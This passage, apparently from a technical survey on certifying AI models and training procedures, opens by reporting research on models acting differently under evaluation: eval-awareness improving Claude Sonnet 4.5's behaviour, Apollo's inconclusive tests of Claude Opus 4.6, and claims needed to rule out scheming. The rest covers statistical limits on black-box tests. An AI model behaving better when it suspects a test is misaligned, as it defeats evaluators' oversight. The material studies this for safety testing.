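A tester with access to a model's internal activity may find differences that its answers don't show. Srivastava analyses a probe, a classifier that reads this activity and flags when the model has entered the state where it behaves unsafely. The tester corrects for the probe's mistakes much as Feng and colleagues do for those of an automated judge. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time in either state, and the tester wants to know the failure rate in deployment to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The tester then needs about 62,000 samples from deployment and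 as many from tests, according to Srivastava's formula.

This is inefficient if the tester can see failures in the samples from use, because 738 of them would then be enough without any probe, by Hoeffding's inequality. The proof also doesn't account for how rare the unsafe state may be in tests. If it makes up one in 10,000 test inputs, the probe will flag about six real cases among the 62,000, along with 6,200 false alarms, so the tester will learn almost nothing about how often the model fails in that state. The tester could instead assume the worst case, that the model always fails in that state, and estimate only how common the state is in use. That takes about 1,150 samples from use, provided the probe's error rates are known and are the same in use as in testing.

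The proviso is serious. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that testers need data from deployment even to check whether a probe detects a model's awareness of tests. A probe that works in tests may fail when the model believes the situation is real.

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned the possibility of a test much less often and misbehaved more, which is evidence that awareness of being tested had improved its results. To treat the new misbehaviour rate as the rate in deployment, a tester would have to assume that the intervention removed all the awareness and changed nothing else.

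Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, encountered this problem when testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model voiced so much suspicion of being tested that Apollo did not consider the results much evidence either way. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, partly to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so.

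Internal access would still be only part of the case for a model's safety. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to support before continuing to build frontier models. The claims are that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it while the developer was using it internally, and that any reasoning about subversion would have been detectable. Random sampling can support the second claim for the tested conditions. With a reliable monitor, it can also support a weaker form of the third, that such attempts are rare. The first claim depends on records of how the developer trained the model, and the fourth depends on the model continuing to write out its reasoning.

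## Certifying a training procedure instead of one model

A certificate for one model lapses when the developer retrains that model. A developer who retrains often might prefer to certify the training procedure once and so cover every model it produces. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, proved that this takes far more data than certifying a single model, unless the tester knows something about how the procedure works.

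Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims into "pay" and "investigate". Every month it runs the same training program on 10,000 recent claims that experts have labelled, and replaces the old model with the new one. The insurer wants to certify that the models this program produces missort fewer than 5% of claims on average.

### The error rate of a model and of a procedure

A model's error rate is the probability that it missorts a random new claim. The procedure's error rate is the average of its models' error rates over all the training sets of 10,000 claims the insurer might draw and any random numbers the program uses. Luo and Barber point out that people often treat the two as the same. For example, a researcher might state that logistic regression performs well on some problem and support this by testing a single fitted model on held-out data.

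Certifying one model is easy. If it makes no errors on 59 fresh claims, the count test shows at the 5% level that its error rate is below 5%. But this result reveals little about the training program. Suppose the program produces a perfect model from 94% of training sets and a model that is always wrong from the other 6%. The program's average error rate is then 6%, above the 5% limit. The insurer will probably get a perfect model the first time, though, and even a million test claims would then reveal no errors. To discover the problem, the insurer has to train again on different claims.

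Which error rate matters depends on the purpose. Someone about to use a model needs that model's error rate, while a researcher proposing a new training method needs the method's error rate. The insurer who plans to test once and retrain every month also needs the method's error rate.

### What the tester may do

Luo and Barber's theorems apply to tests that treat the training program as a black box that takes in data sets and outputs models. The tester may run the program on any data set, including parts of the real data, resampled data and invented claims. They may set the random seed, inspect each finished model in full and use what they learn to choose the next data set. They may repeat this any finite number of times, but they can't read the program's code.

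This definition includes cross-validation, the usual way of reusing scarce data. In ten-fold cross-validation, the tester divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. The definition excludes any test that depends on the worst effect one additional claim could have on the model, because finding it could take infinitely many training runs.

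If losses, such as the money lost on wrongly paid claims, have no upper limit, no valid black-box test has more power than its level for any program, however much data the tester has. The reason is much the same as for the spending agent, except that a rare claim in the training data can now trigger the disaster.

### How many training sets a certificate needs

For losses with a maximum, such as counting each error as 1, the highest possible power depends on N/n. Here *N* is the number of labelled claims available and *n* the number the program uses in each run. Let α be the level, τ the limit on the procedure's error rate, R its true error rate, and R_max the error rate of the worst possible model. Apart from a correction that is negligible for large *N*, Luo and Barber proved that

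power ≤ α × (1 + (τ − R)/(R_max − τ))^(N/n).

Suppose the insurer's program never makes an error. Then R is zero and R_max is 100%, because reversing every answer of a perfect model produces one that is always wrong. With a level and a limit of 5%, the formula reduces to 5% divided by 0.95^(N/n):

| Training sets' worth of data (N/n) | Labelled claims | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.3% |
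| 10 | 100,000 | 8.4% |
| 30 | 300,000 | 23% |
| 50 | 500,000 | 65% |
| 59 | 590,000 | 100% |

With ten months of data, even a perfect program has only about an 8% chance of getting a certificate. The insurer would need almost five years of data to be nearly certain of one.

The proof constructs a flawed program that the tester would probably mistake for the perfect one. The tester uses only finitely many claims, but infinitely many are possible, so some claim has almost no chance of appearing in the test. The flawed program works exactly like the perfect one unless its training data include this claim, in which case it returns a model that is always wrong. Suppose this claim makes up about one in 195,000 claims in the flawed program's world. A training set of 10,000 claims then includes it 5% of the time, so the flawed program's error rate is 5% and it should not be certified.

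If the tester has 100,000 claims, there is a 60% chance that none of them is the harmful one. In that case the tester sees exactly what the perfect program would have produced, however many times they resample the data and retrain. By the same argument as for the spending agent and its unsafe counterpart, the perfect program's chance of getting a certificate is at most the 5% level divided by 0.6, or about 8%.

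### Why reusing the data does not help much

A simple test nearly reaches this limit. The insurer splits its data into separate sets of 10,001 claims, trains a model on 10,000 claims from each set and tests it on the remaining claim. The results are independent, and each is an error with a probability equal to the procedure's error rate, so the count test applies. With 59 sets, the insurer issues the certificate if every model is right. With ten sets, a procedure with the maximum allowed error rate of 5% gets every answer right 60% of the time, so the insurer could certify only one in twelve, chosen at random, of the procedures that do so.

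In the worst case, only the number of independent training sets matters, so testing each model on one claim is enough. More claims would give a better estimate of each model's error rate, but they wouldn't show whether the program occasionally produces a terrible model.

Cross-validation has limits even when the goal is to estimate the error rate of a single model trained on all the data. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) studies algorithms that choose the model with the fewest errors on the training data. With *n* data points and *k* folds, the worst-case mean squared error of cross-validation is at least of order √k/n for every such algorithm, compared with 1/n for a separate test set of *n* points. For some algorithms the error is of order k/n, which is no better than testing on a single fold.

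In practice, cross-validation can be much better than these worst cases. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that averaging over 20 random splits of real data reduced evaluation noise as much as using a test set up to 11 times larger. In simulations with 200 splits, the equivalent test set was about five to 15 times larger, depending on the learning algorithm. However, their measure covers only the noise from having few test cases, and leaves out how much the error rate varies between trained models, which the insurer most needs to know.

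### Assuming that single cases matter little

Many training algorithms are stable, meaning that removing one case from the training data barely changes the resulting model. Luo and Barber proved that assuming stability usually doesn't rule out the flawed program, even though its model depends so heavily on a single claim. The limit on power stays exactly the same if the tester assumes only that removing one of the 10,000 claims changes whether the model is right on at most one new claim in 5,000, on average.

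The assumption does not help, because the flawed program satisfies it. Removing a claim from the training data makes a difference only if that claim is the harmful one, and the chance of that is about one in 195,000. This kind of stability is an average over training sets, so a rare claim can still have a very large effect.

A much stronger assumption does help. Let β be the average change in loss when one training case is removed. For a program that uses no random numbers, the average gap between a model's error rate and the procedure's is at most 2*n*β. To keep this gap within one percentage point, the insurer would have to assume that removing a training claim affects the result on at most one new claim in two million. All the program's models would then perform almost alike, so testing one of them would nearly settle the question about the program. Luo and Barber describe this as a sharp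 transition, because stability either makes the two questions almost equivalent or leaves the procedure as hard to certify as before.

### Testing for stability

Since stability would be so useful, the insurer might try to certify it first. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, had already shown that this runs into the same obstacle. They call a procedure stable if removing one training case changes the prediction for a new case by more than ε with a probability of at most δ. The null hypothesis is that this probability is higher. If its true value is δ* and the data are enough for κ separate training sets, every valid black-box test satisfies

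power ≤ α × ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^κ.

With one training set, a test at the 5% level with δ = 5% has at most a 5.3% chance of certifying even a perfectly stable procedure. The best test trains the model twice, with and without the last training case, and compares the two predictions for one new case. Further training runs on resampled or invented data do not increase the test's power.

Kim and Barber consider this less worrying for someone who only wants to study an algorithm on small samples, because κ is then large. It is a serious problem for someone who needs stability as an assumption for another method. For example, some methods for giving predictions a range leave out training cases in turn instead of setting data aside, and their guarantees typically require stability at the full sample size, where κ is 1. Knowing that the algorithm produces only simple models, such as straight lines,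 barely helps, because a complicated algorithm can choose between simple models in complicated ways.

Testing stability is far harder for the insurer than testing the error rate directly. With only two possible answers, a changed prediction is the same as a changed result, so the insurer would have to certify that δ is at most one in two million. By Kim and Barber's formula, the insurer would need data for about six million training runs to be nearly certain of certifying a perfectly stable program, compared with 59 for the error rate.

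Kim and Barber assumed that there are infinitely many possible data points and put no limit on computing. Luo and Barber (2024) removed both assumptions in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*. If the tester can feed a total of *B* training cases into the program, the limit on power has the same form as before, with B/n in place of κ. A tester with unlimited data but only ten training runs therefore has at most an 8.4% chance of certifying a perfectly stable program when δ is 5%. This is because a program may go wrong only for a small share of random seeds, which ten runs will probably miss.

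More computing can make up for scarce data only if the tester can try essentially every possible value. A claim form with 40 yes-or-no questions, for example, can be filled in about 1.1 trillion ways. A budget of 10,000 training runs covers at most 100 million of these, or 0.01%, so the limit hardly changes. Luo and Barber suggest studying programs that are only partly unknown, such as a complex method for extracting features followed by a simple regression.

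### Building stability into the program

The insurer can also make its program stable by design. In bagging, a developer trains many models on random subsets of the data and averages their outputs. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, give a general theory of such averaging, which includes an earlier result on bagging as a special case. If each output lies between 0 and 1 and each subset contains a share *p* of the *n* training cases, then removing a random case changes the averaged output by a mean squared amount of at most

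p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

This holds for any data and any underlying program, so the insurer doesn't have to assume or test anything. With 10,000 claims and subsets of 100, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.0005. If the insurer measures error as the distance between the model's score and the right answer, 0 or 1, a second version of Luo and Barber's inequality limits the typical gap between one model's average error and the procedure's to √*n* times the root-mean-square change, or five percentage points.

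A gap of five points is too large when the limit is 5%. Reducing it to one point would require subsets of only four claims, too few to train a useful model. With ten million claims, the same share gives subsets of 4,000, which might be enough for a good model. Barber and Samworth leave open how much performance a program loses through averaging. A program that ignores its data and always gives the same answer is perfectly stable, and *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) studies how stability and accuracy conflict.

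### Comparing an old program with a new one

The insurer may also want to replace the training program and certify that the new one is better. Luo and Barber prove a similar limit for such comparisons. If perfect sorting is possible and the new program's error rate is ten percentage points lower, a test at the 5% level with enough data for ten training runs has at most a 13% chance of detecting the improvement. Near-certain detection requires enough data for at least 32 runs.

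Again, assuming that both programs are stable makes no difference unless the assumption is very strong. It may not even justify the usual confidence intervals for the easier question of which program's models, among those trained during cross-validation, do better on average. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) studied the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The usual interval for a single Lasso program contained the true error about as often as intended, but the interval for the difference between two Lasso programs with slightly different settings missed the true value far too often. More data does not solve the problem, because the difference between such similar programs shrinks so quickly as the data grow that even small instabilities are large in comparison.

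### Large models that are trained once

A developer who puts nearly all its data into one large training run has an N/n of about 1. In the insurer's example, this would limit the power to 5.3%, barely better than chance. The developer can still certify the resulting model with fresh test cases, which is enough if people will use only that model. But a claim that the training recipe reliably produces safe models needs evidence other than black-box tests of this kind.

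The developer could certify the recipe for smaller training sets, each containing 1/59 of the data. Applying that certificate to the model trained on all the data would require the modelling assumption that performance changes predictably with the amount of data. The models trained on less data would probably also be less accurate, and so less likely to meet the limit.

Updates that use little data are easier to certify. If a developer starts each month from the same large model and adjusts it with 1,000 new examples, only the adjustment has to be certified, and 59 runs take about 59,000 examples. A developer could also repeat the training on the same data with 59 different random seeds and test each model on one fresh case. This requires little extra data but a great deal of computing, and the certificate covers only reruns on that data set.

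### Certificates that survive an update

Even with data for 59 training runs, the insurer's certificate would have two weaknesses. It limits only the average error rate, so in one month out of 25 the program could still produce a model that is wrong on every claim. It also assumes that future claims come from the same population as the test claims, which is doubtful if fraudsters change their methods or the insurer enters a new market.

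Testing every new model takes fewer claims than certifying the training program and is more informative. If the insurer approves each month's model only when it makes no errors on 107 fresh claims, the chance of approving even one model with an error rate of 5% or more during the year is at most 5%. This requires 1,284 claims a year, compared with about 590,000 to certify the program.

The insurer can still obtain a lasting guarantee by making the monthly test part of the procedure. Suppose it uses a new model only if the model sorts 59 fresh claims without an error, and otherwise has its experts sort that month's claims. A model with error rate *r* passes with probability (1 − *r*)^59, so it adds *r*(1 − *r*)^59 to the average rate of model errors. This product is largest when *r* is one in 60, so the average rate of model errors can't exceed 0.62%, whatever the training program does.

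This doesn't contradict Luo and Barber's theorem, which is about testers who know nothing about how a procedure works. The insurer knows that this procedure includes a test, and can prove the guarantee from that fact alone. The guarantee holds even if claims change from month to month, provided each month's test claims are a random sample of the claims the model will sort. But the insurer has to keep testing as long as it keeps retraining, and a model with a 1% error rate would fail the monthly test 45% of the time.
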